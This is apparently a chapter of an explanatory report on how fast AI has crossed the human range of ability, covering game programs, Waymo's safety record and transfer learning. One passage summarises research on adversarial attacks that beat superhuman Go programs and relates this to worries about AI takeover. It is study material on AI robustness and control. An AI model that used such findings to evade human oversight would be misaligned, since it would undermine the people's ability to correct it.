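| **Similarity:** modest extra hardware | Brains about four times the size of a chimpanzee's | Companies can multiply their computing power within a few years | Whether AI could make large gains without new chip factories |
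| **Difference:** what brings success | Surviving offspring, with little reward for science or teaching | Mostly usefulness, though training often rewards it indirectly | Whether weaker but useful systems come first and give warning |
| **Difference:** gaps in ability | An animal with a serious weakness dies | People do whatever the AI can't | Whether usefulness rises smoothly |
| **Difference:** passing on what is learned | Almost nothing survived death until culture developed | Developers save data, code and results | Whether to expect a surge like the one culture caused |
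| **Difference:** starting knowledge | Early hominins had to build it up | Models train on most of what people have written | How soon AI reaches human level |
| **Difference:** copying | People take years to learn a skill, and learn it imperfectly | A copy has the whole skill at once | How quickly one advance spreads |
| **Difference:** redesign | People couldn't redesign their own brains | AI already helps to build its successors | How fast progress could be beyond human level |
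| **Difference:** time scale | About 25 years per generation | Months between models | How long people have to respond |

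## How narrow AI passed human performance in games and driving

Board games give more direct evidence than evolution does about how fast AI can pass through the range of human ability. Within living memory, programs went from beginner level to far above the best players, and their results were recorded along the way. Driving is a harder test, because a car has to deal with pedestrians, weather and other drivers rather than a single opponent who takes turns.

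### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used rules written by experts to judge positions and checked about 200 million of them a second. This approach failed at Go, in which players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, nobody could write rules of thumb for Go that worked well enough.

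Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge Go positions. Its engineers trained a neural network to predict the moves in a large collection of human games, then had it play against itself. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from trained systems, includes AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee, which went against centuries of accepted wisdom and gave human players new strategies to study.

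AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, used no human games at all. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone:

1. **Propose and judge.** A neural network takes a position and gives each possible move a probability, *p*. It also gives the position a value, *v*, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).
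2. **Search.** Before each move, the program explores possible continuations several hundred times. It favors moves that the network rates highly and that it hasn't yet tried much. How often it tried each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which are usually better than *p* because they take the opponent's replies into account.
3. **Play.** The program plays both sides, choosing moves according to π, until the game ends with a result *z* of 1, 0 or −1.
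4. **Learn.** The training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the network's forecasts get closer to the real results. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and went on to win, the error is 0.8², or 0.64. The second term shrinks as the network's proposed moves get closer to the ones the search rated highly, and the third keeps the numbers in θ from growing too large. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to learn from. This is limited self-improvement, since the learning method never changed.

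| Game | Program overtaken | Training time needed | Result of a 100-game match after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo | Under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 8 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero, a later version |

The training times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the games. Four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than two years on a single chip. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess over its full training. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000.

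Chess programmers also complained that the match allowed exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish normally adjusts how long it spends on each move. DeepMind responded with a 1,000-game match under more normal conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it won by making better choices about which positions to examine.

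*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to be both general and strong, because one design worked for three games. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so nothing AlphaZero learned about chess helped it at Go. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, reached a similar level in all three games and also learned dozens of Atari video games, without using the rules to plan ahead.

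### Decades from beginner to champion

Silver and colleagues' training times exclude the decades of research that came before. AI Impacts (2020) has estimated how long AI took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players:

| Task | Beginner level | Champion level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | 38 |
| Go | By 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
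| StarCraft, a video game of war and strategy | 1998 | 2018 | 20 or 21 |

AI took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at labeling photographs, but the gap between those levels is smaller than the gap between a beginner and a champion.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives rough dates. The starting point comes from a graph whose sources the researchers couldn't find. They chose 2006 as the end point instead of 1997 because winning one match that year didn't prove that Deep Blue was the better player. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902, higher than any human has achieved.

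The end points for draughts and StarCraft are less certain. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), the program Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley in 1994, then became champion without having beaten him when he withdrew because of illness. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) counts DeepMind's AlphaStar as having reached a high professional level when it beat a strong player 5–0. How well AlphaStar compares with human players depends on whether it is allowed to give commands faster than human hands can.

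AI took decades to cross the range of human skill in these games, whereas in Bostrom's talk it does so in moments. Most of those decades were spent reaching the level of a good amateur. Go programs played like strong amateurs by about 2011, and AlphaGo went from beating Fan Hui to beating Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in 19 months. Professional Go players therefore faced no serious challenge from programs for nearly 50 years, and were then overtaken in less than two.

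Much of the progress also came from faster computers. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, it grew more than 20-million-fold during the 49 years that chess took. So even if the human range is wide when measured in computing power, AI can cross it quickly if developers add computing power quickly.

Programs also kept improving after they passed the best humans. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated *D* points below an opponent should score, on average,

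1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half. The best program in 2020 had a rating of 3558, and the best human rating ever is 2882. With a gap of 676 points, the human would score about 2%. This is only approximate, because programs mostly get their ratings from playing each other. In Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that by October 2017 DeepMind had a version that won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke Jie in May. Draughts programs did reach a limit, but it came from the game. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

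### Was AlphaGo a jump?

The president of the British Go Association called AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), an essay published the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, argues that much of the jump came from greater resources. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program had reportedly used. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people working on it, while Facebook's rival program had one or two.

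DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, so Brundage could separate the effect of hardware from the effect of better algorithms. The smallest version, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, and perhaps no stronger than the newest of them. Adding hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. A player rated 800 points below an opponent would win about 1% of their games.

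AlphaGo's victory was less surprising than people remember. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, although the designer of one leading program had expected to wait another decade. Brundage thinks AlphaGo may have been a few years early compared with what small teams had achieved on small computers, but he doubts it was early at all after accounting for its extra people, data and hardware.

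He acknowledges that AlphaGo's network beat all the earlier programs even without any search, which weakens his argument because it shows that DeepMind's ideas did matter. Adjusting for hardware also shows only that the algorithm wasn't a huge leap, and Lee Sedol played AlphaGo with all its hardware. If a company suddenly spends a hundred times as much on a problem as anyone before it, everyone else sees a jump in performance, whether it came from the algorithm or the hardware. Outspending everyone else by that much is harder in general AI today, because several companies already spend about as much as they can.

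### Champions that amateurs' victims can beat

A program that beats every human champion can still lose to very weak opponents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. These opponents won nearly all their games against it by playing in unusual ways that led it into serious blunders, but they otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat them. Human experts could also learn the strategy and use it against several superhuman programs.

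KataGo beats champions, champions beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the opponents that beat KataGo. A single rating can't represent this circle, because ratings assume that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. Grace's date for superhuman Go partly depends on the same assumption, because she infers how one version would do against Ke Jie from its games against another version.

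*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defenses against this weakness, including a different type of neural network and repeated training against new attackers. Some stopped the old attacks, but none withstood new opponents trained to beat the defended program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, and people could handle them easily.

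Researchers found a weakness in KataGo, a Go program far above human level, by letting their attackers play a fixed copy of it repeatedly. Go should have been an easy place to fix such a weakness, since the program is so strong and an attacker can only make legal moves. A system can therefore be superhuman on average and still have weaknesses that people can exploit. That is mildly encouraging for people who worry about AI takeover, but people might not get to practice repeatedly against a fixed copy of a hostile AI.

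### Racing in games, drones and cars

Racing is closer to ordinary driving than Go is, because the vehicle moves continuously and mistakes happen in fractions of a second. But everyone on the track goes the same way and knows the course. Sony trained its program Gran Turismo Sophy by reinforcement learning in a realistic PlayStation racing game. In July 2021 a team of top human players beat a team of Sophy cars by 86 points to 70. After further training, Sophy won a rematch in October by 104 to 52. The game gave Sophy the exact positions of the track and the other cars, which a real car doesn't get.

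Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, had to work out its position from its own camera and motion sensors. It learned in a simulation that the researchers corrected using data from real flights. In 2022 it raced three human champions on a small indoor course and won 15 of 25 races. Its fastest time was half a second better than any of theirs. But it had trained for that course and hadn't learned to recover from a crash. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. It had only one forward-facing camera, and its designers hadn't built the course.

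AI has done less well at racing full-size cars. At the first driverless race in Abu Dhabi, in April 2024, several cars spun or stopped on the track. Daniil Kvyat, a former Formula 1 driver, drove a similar car and lapped about ten seconds faster than the best of them. Later versions came much closer to his times. A crashed drone is cheap to replace and a crashed PlayStation car costs nothing, so their designers could tolerate far more mistakes.

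### Waymo's record on public roads

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In an early study covering 7.14 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers.

The same group then published a larger, peer-reviewed study that divides crashes by type, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covered 56.7 million miles up to the end of January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crash data from reports that companies must file with the federal government. For the human benchmark, they used police reports and estimates of miles driven, matched to the places, road types and vehicle types in Waymo's service. They counted every crash regardless of who caused it.

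| Type of crash | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | Any reported injury | 96% (confidence interval 87–99%) |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | An airbag went off | 91% (confidence interval 76–98%) |
| With a pedestrian | Any reported injury | 92% |
| With a cyclist | Any reported injury | 82% |
| With a motorcyclist | Any reported injury | 82% |

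The figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists come from Waymo's own summary of the study. A confidence interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data, so the real reduction in intersection injuries could plausibly be as low as 87%. Waymo wasn't significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types, but some types are so rare that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

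Waymo has since driven much farther. The city mileages on its website add up to 271 million miles by June 2026, across Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Over that distance, Waymo claims 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. That works out to about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,030 for human drivers.

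Waymo's figures imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A count that small depends heavily on luck. If crashes happen independently, a true average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 could easily produce a count of three. Before allowing for any error in the human benchmark, that range corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

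Deaths are rarer still. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the US crash death rate as about 1.34 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about 0.76 deaths over the 56.7 million miles in Kusano and colleagues' study. When the expected number of deaths is *m*, the chance of none is e^(−*m*), so cars no safer than human drivers would have a 47% chance of completing the study without a death. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is 3.6, which is only just enough to start drawing conclusions. The national rate also includes fast rural roads, so the expected number for city streets would be lower.

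### Who checked the figures

Waymo's own researchers led both studies and the company supplied the mileage, so they had a clear interest in the result, though anyone can check the federal crash reports, which are public. Insurance claims give a partly separate test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million miles, done by the insurer Swiss Re together with Waymo, that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared only with recent cars that have modern safety features, so Waymo's newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

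*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crashes involving driverless cars, which use automated driving systems (ADS), with the mix involving human-driven cars. This method doesn't need mileage data, so the study can include every driverless operator that files reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often. It can still test whether Waymo's results are consistent. If all crashes fell by 80% and intersection crashes fell by 96%, intersection crashes should make up a fifth of their former share (0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 0.2). The study finds that the two kinds of evidence agree in direction.

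Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida matched crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles in similar conditions. They found that automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations, but more likely when turning and at dawn or dusk. Their data mixed several companies and included cars with a person at the wheel, so these weaknesses may not apply to Waymo.

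Critics quoted in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) object that Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, so they have fewer occupants to injure. Waymo replies that an empty car can still injure people outside it, and the large reduction in pedestrian injuries supports this. The critics also note that Waymo's total mileage is a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. This objection is weak because the precision of a crash rate depends on the number of crashes counted, not on Waymo's share of national mileage.

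The limits on where Waymo drives are more serious. Quartz (2026) reports that its cars stay on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo has used human benchmarks that cover surface streets but not freeways. Waymo's record also depends partly on people. When a car encounters something confusing, it can request help from remote staff, who answer questions but, according to Waymo, don't steer. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars requested help at traffic lights that had gone out, and some stopped and blocked the road.

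### What regulators found

Regulators have found problems that don't show up in crash rates. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating Waymo in May 2024 after reports that its cars had hit gates, chains and other obstacles that a competent driver would avoid. Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars to update their software, and the agency closed the case in July 2025.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened another investigation into Waymo in October 2025 because its cars had passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December. The school district in Austin reported that violations had continued after an earlier software update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation. Passing a stopped school bus usually hurts no one, so it hardly affects injury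 statistics, but any single case could kill a child.

Good results at one company are also weak evidence about the others. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors closed the service in December 2024.

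Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes with injuries per mile than the average human driver, on the mapped city streets where Waymo operates and with remote staff available. That average includes drunk, tired and distracted people. The evidence doesn't yet show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, that they are safer than a careful, sober driver, or that they could drive safely in places Waymo hasn't prepared for.

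### Why roads took longer than forecast

Robin Hanson has a useful suggestion for judging feats like AlphaGo's. In his conversation with AI Impacts, he says that experienced researchers can list the simplifying assumptions that made such a problem easier. For Go, the list is long:

- The rules never change, and the program knows them exactly.
- Both players can see everything that matters.
- The game always ends in a clear result, so the training algorithm knows what to reward.
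- The program can practice against itself, at almost no cost, and a lost game hurts nobody.

The last item in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains why AlphaZero could master a new board game but couldn't learn to invent rockets. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself millions of times and seeing who wins, which it can't do with rocket design.

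Driving doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. Traffic laws are fixed, but other people's behavior isn't, and a parked van can hide a child from a car's sensors. Developers do train driving systems in simulation, but the results depend on how well the simulation imitates human behavior. Simulated pedestrians do only what programmers thought of or what real people were recorded doing.

Progress in driving is also hard to judge because crashes are rare. At 2.80 injury crashes per million miles, an ordinary driver who covers 13,000 miles a year would have one about every 27 years. A system ten times as dangerous would still average nearly three years between injury crashes. It would look excellent in a demonstration, and its developers could easily believe they had almost finished.

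Driverless cars improved quickly in early contests but reached the public more slowly than some of their developers predicted. In 2004 the best vehicle in a US government contest covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course, and a year later five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, and still serves only a small part of the country.

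AlphaGo arrived well before some experts expected it, while driverless cars arrived years late. Forecasts of general AI could be wrong in either direction. General AI is mostly more like driving, since much of what people do has no fixed rules and is not easy to practice. Writing software and proving theorems are closer to Go because a computer can check many of the answers, so AI might pass people in those fields long before it can do everything else they do.

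Neither games nor driving gives any reason to think AI will stop at human level. Brundage makes the same point about Atari games, where programs were near human ability only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, before most of their scores went far higher. This removes one possible objection to the second species argument, that AI trained by people might never do much better than people.

None of these systems has gained any power outside its task. AlphaGo could only choose moves, and its training rewarded only winning at Go. DeepMind retired it from competition in 2017, and it could hardly have resisted, since it had no information about anything beyond the board. Waymo's cars can do more physical damage, but people charge them, repair them, choose where they operate and can take them off the road. These systems show that AI can greatly exceed human ability at a task without trying to control anything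 else, although none of them was ever able to try.

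## Whether skill at one task carries over to others

Deep Blue played chess well but couldn't even play draughts. Hanson told AI Impacts that people in the 1960s thought that if they could solve chess, they could solve anything, because whatever played chess well had to be smart and could surely learn other work. This is a reasonable way to judge people, since somebody who is good at chess, law and physics can probably pick up accounting.

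Transfer learning means using what was learned on one task to learn or perform another better or faster. Without it, a long list of AI successes is weak evidence of general ability. Suppose AI beats people at a hundred tasks. If developers trained a separate system for each, the list mostly reflects how much work they did, and the next task will need its own data and training. If a single system does all hundred, and learned the later ones more easily than the early ones, it will probably manage the next one too.

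The second species argument is about a system that can cope with situations nobody trained it for. Cortés couldn't practice on Tenochtitlan, so he had to rely on what he had learned in the Caribbean.

### One method or one trained system

AlphaZero's learning method worked for three board games, but each network it produced could play only one. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Scott Alexander suggests that people who dismiss AI as "just an algorithm" are usually thinking of the finished Go player and forgetting the learning algorithm that produced it. That learning algorithm can also learn chess.

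Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *A Generalist Agent*. They note that researchers more often reused one design with different weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) for each task. The best board-game programs worked this way.

A general method lets a company automate tasks one at a time, wherever it has enough data or a good simulator. A trained system that carries its skills over to new tasks could also be useful where data is scarce and practice is impossible, as in much of politics, war and business.

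### How to measure transfer

Imagine a program that learns a racing game from scratch. It starts with a score of 0, needs 10 hours of practice to reach 80, and eventually levels off at 90. A second copy has already learned a different racing game. It starts at 30, reaches 80 in 4 hours, and levels off at 95. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes three measures that capture the difference:

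- **Head start** ("jumpstart"): the second copy begins 30 points higher.
- **Faster learning** ("time to threshold"): it reaches 80 six hours sooner.
- **Higher final level** ("asymptotic performance"): it ends up 5 points better.

Earlier training can also worsen performance on a new task, which researchers call negative transfer. If the first game's brake button is the second game's accelerator, the experienced copy might play worse than the beginner at first.

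Measures of transfer can disagree, so a claim that skill transfers should be stated with the measure used. According to *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the final level mostly indicates mastery of the new task, while the head start is better evidence of generalization. The head start matters most for predicting how an AI would handle an emergency.

The comparison also depends on whether the earlier training time is counted. If the first racing game took 20 hours, the experienced copy needed 24 hours in total to reach 80, compared with the beginner's 10. The earlier training saves time overall only if the program goes on to learn other games. At six hours saved per game, it comes out ahead on the fourth new game. Similarly, companies spend so much on training one large language model because they can spread the cost over thousands of uses.

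### What English is worth to a programmer

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in units of data. They trained language models of many sizes to predict code in the programming language Python. Some models started from scratch and others had first trained on English text. For each model that had read English, they worked out how much extra Python a fresh model of the same size would have needed to do equally well. They called this the effective data transferred, *D*_T, and found that it roughly followed

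*D*_T = *k* × (*D*_F)^α × *N*^β

where *D*_F is the amount of Python the pretrained model went on to study, in characters, and *N* is the number of weights in the model, with minor exceptions. For transfer from English to Python, *k* is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million weights that studies 300,000 characters of Python, about as much text as a short novel:

- 300,000^0.18 ≈ 9.7
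- 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 774
- *D*_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

So training on English helped the model as much as training on about 475 times its actual amount of Python would have. Hernandez and colleagues' graph of this case shows a multiple closer to 1,000. They fitted the formula to many models at once, so it can be off by a factor of two for any one of them.

With ten times as much Python to train on, the benefit falls from a factor of 475 to about 72. Transfer therefore helps most where data is scarce. When small models had plenty of Python, those trained on English first performed worse than those trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and compare it to athletes who take up a sport late and have to overcome bad habits.

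More closely related material helps more, though not enormously. If code in other programming languages replaces half of the English, the formula gives 546 million characters in the same example, nearly four times as much as with English alone. For a model ten times larger, the English-only figure would be about 2.4 times as high.

They tested only one target, Python, and only one type of network. Their formula also sets no limit on how much a bigger model can gain. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds a "transfer gap", which stays the same no matter how much data a model is trained on beforehand. If that is right, some tasks will always require a lot of training on the task itself.

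### From one game at a time to one network

DeepMind's first well-known game-playing program, from 2015, used a single design to learn 49 Atari games, but it trained a separate network for each. Those networks didn't transfer even to slight variations of a game. In 2017, researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle in Breakout a little higher up the screen, and a program that had mastered the original version played badly.

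DeepMind next tried training on so many games that memorizing any one would be useless. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated world of ramps, platforms and movable objects. A computer generated its games by combining simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or standing near a yellow one while watching an opponent. The agents (programs that choose their own actions) trained on about 700,000 games. Another part of the system kept selecting games that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. In one comparison, performance fell by about 65% without this selection.

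The final agent scored in every test game that a human could score in, though it hadn't trained on any of them. It also played hide and seek and capture the flag reasonably well on its first attempt. In one test, researchers put the agent's target on a high platform and removed all the ramps, which never happened in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the platform, froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues concede that the agent may just have had a habit of moving objects around when it was stuck.

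An agent "scored" if it met its goal for just one of the 900 moments in a game, which is a low bar. The games shared the same controls, physics and four object shapes. The training set didn't include hide and seek, but it did include games in which the agent had to keep another player in view. So XLand shows transfer between games in one large family.

A year later, DeepMind trained a network called Gato on 604 tasks. With one set of weights, it could chat, caption images, play Atari games and control a robot arm. It learned the games mostly by imitating recordings of specialist programs, and got at least half of the specialists' score on more than 450 tasks. But Gato matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human at 44.

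Doing many tasks isn't the same as transferring between them, so Reed and colleagues also left four tasks out of the training data. They then gave smaller versions of Gato some demonstrations of each one and compared them with a network that started from nothing:

| New task | After training on everything else | After training only on images and text |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a cart | Best result | No benefit |
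| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Best result | Worse than starting from nothing |
| Collecting apples in a 3D maze | Helped, but no more than similar mazes alone | Helped |
| Boxing on Atari | No benefit | No benefit |

*A Generalist Agent* suggests that boxing gained nothing because it looks so unlike everything else in the data. The most impressive transfer was between two very similar tasks. Gato had seen a robot put red blocks on blue ones, and after 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network that learned from those demonstrations alone succeeded once in 200 attempts.

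OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could attempt a new task from a description and a few examples, without any change to its weights, which no Atari program could do. But a language model trained on much of the internet has probably seen something similar to most tasks people give it, so its good answers might come from memory. To test whether skill carries over, researchers now look for tasks that can't be in the training text, or train a model further in one subject and see whether it improves in others.

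### Games the model hasn't played

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is a version of the company's language model Gemini that plays 3D video games by watching the screen and operating a simulated keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that ordinary Gemini models did poorly in the system's ten training environments before they had learned to play. The small model on which SIMA 2 is based completed 3.2% of the tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. Being able to explain how to chop down a tree hardly helped Gemini press the right keys to do it.

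After training on recordings of human players and then by reinforcement learning, SIMA 2 came close to experienced human players in those environments. DeepMind then tested it on two games left out of this training. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, whereas its predecessor, which wasn't built on Gemini, managed only two. Each category allowed 15 attempts and a few successes could be enough, so this isn't a 52% success rate. SIMA 2 also beat its predecessor in ASKA, a Viking survival game so recent that little had been written about it. It could also follow instructions in French or emoji, although all its training in games had used English.

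People who were new to these games succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks. DeepMind concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time player, but cautions against reading too much into the comparison. The researchers had trouble measuring beginners because people learned so fast that they were no longer beginners after two or three tasks. SIMA 2 starts a new game nearly as well as a person does, but there is no sign that it can learn anywhere near as fast. It did improve at ASKA by practicing on its own, but only over repeated rounds of training in which Gemini scored its attempts.

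Learning to play also made the model worse at other things. It scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini on a coding test, 15.4% lower on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a science test. DeepMind calls this a minor regression, but a 19.5% drop would take a model from 50 correct answers in a hundred to about 40, which seems a large loss in return for learning to play.

ARC-AGI-3 was designed to test this ability to handle something new. It consists of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in September.

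According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are genuine and come from the same model on the same day. A language model plays through a harness, software that shows it the game, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can refer to. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with the other harness, which let it use features that OpenAI had designed for managing long histories.

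The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models. The higher one suggests that GPT-6 Astra failed mostly because it lost track of what had happened earlier in a game, not because the puzzles were too hard to understand. But OpenAI's engineers supplied part of that solution, so the higher figure doesn't reflect the model's ability alone.

Either score is far above any from the spring, which is good evidence of transfer to unfamiliar games. It is weaker evidence of transfer to unfamiliar kinds of problem, because the foundation publishes sample games and developers have had months to train models on similar ones. GPT-6 Astra may have become good at this family of puzzles the way DeepMind's agents became good at XLand.

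### Whether Snake helps with algebra

Developers now improve language models largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. If this training made models better at everything, progress in those subjects would be a reliable sign of progress in others.

*Breaking Barriers* (2025) compares models before and after this training. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.08% on mathematics and 5.82% on code. On tasks that depend more on knowledge and less on structured reasoning, they lost 0.27%, which is practically no change. Training on the knowledge-heavy tasks improved mathematics, but not the other way around.

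Studies that trained models on games disagree about how far the benefits reach:

- *lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports that practice at Tetris or at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, helped with other games and with planning. It also improved results in a simulated online shop by at least 6%. It didn't help with school mathematics problems or database queries.
- *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports that a fairly small model trained on simple arcade games like Snake got better at Atari games it hadn't seen, and also at mathematics questions with pictures. Training on two games worked better than training on either alone.
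- *Stratagem* (2026) argues that rewarding a model only for winning also strengthens habits that are useless outside the game. Its method gives extra weight to games in which the model reasoned in ways that would apply elsewhere, and it reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and code.
- *GlyphBench* (2026) compares the same model after training on games, on 100 mathematics problems or on 100 coding problems. On a separate set of reasoning puzzles, the model trained on games did best at algebra and graphs, while the one trained on mathematics did best at geometry.

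Variety may have mattered more than the games themselves, as it did in XLand. It would be odd if games were inherently better than mathematics for teaching algebra. But a model can soon learn all it can from a hundred mathematics problems, whereas a game keeps producing new positions.

Snake contains no algebra, so the models must have known the algebra already. Practice in working through several steps and checking the result most likely helped them use what they had learned from text. That would also explain why *Breaking Barriers* found no gain on tasks that require more knowledge. If so, the way of working carries over to other tasks, but a model still has to get its knowledge of medicine or law from somewhere else.

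### Driving in a new city

A driver who moves from Phoenix to Atlanta doesn't need new lessons. Waymo's cars also keep some of their skill in a new city, since traffic lights and pedestrians are much the same everywhere. But the company first maps the streets, then tests with a person at the wheel, and opens to the public only after further checks. It has also run separate tests in snow, and in 2025 it began collecting data in Tokyo, where people drive on the left. Waymo doesn't publish how much extra data each city takes, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the system's skill carries over.

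Wayve, a British company whose driving system doesn't rely on detailed maps, trained the system mostly in Britain and took it to San Francisco in 2024. Wayve says that about 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks, brought the system up to its British standard, even though Americans drive on the other side of the road. A human driver from London usually needs only days to adapt. Wayve chose the measure of success itself, and a person was still supervising, so the result doesn't show that a driverless taxi could make the same move.

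A self-driving car company's expansion is limited by how quickly its system adapts and by the need to show that its cars are safe in each new place. Serious crashes are so rare that showing this takes a great many miles, so expansion would look gradual from outside even if the system's skill carried over perfectly.

### One general learner or many tools

Alexander thinks the distinction between narrow and general AI misleads people if they take it too seriously. In 2021 he predicted that learning systems would keep learning a wider range of tasks. They had gone from learning only Go to learning any board game, and were starting to learn skills such as writing and art. He expected them to learn any game or skill next, then whole fields and careers, and eventually to be able to act in the world and pursue long-term goals. He bases this partly on biology. The human brain seems to him like a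 much bigger rat brain, so he suspects intelligence comes from making a general "blob of learning-ability" larger and giving it enough data.

Hanson thinks intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general. He argues that most of the value in companies, schools and whole economies comes from many specific tools, and he sees no reason for minds to differ. He suspects that academics favor the opposite view because they admire people like the mathematician John von Neumann, who seem to have a few superior abilities rather than 100,000 slightly better ones. He also doubts that researchers could yet reproduce everything an insect does, since an insect copes with countless small problems in a messy world.

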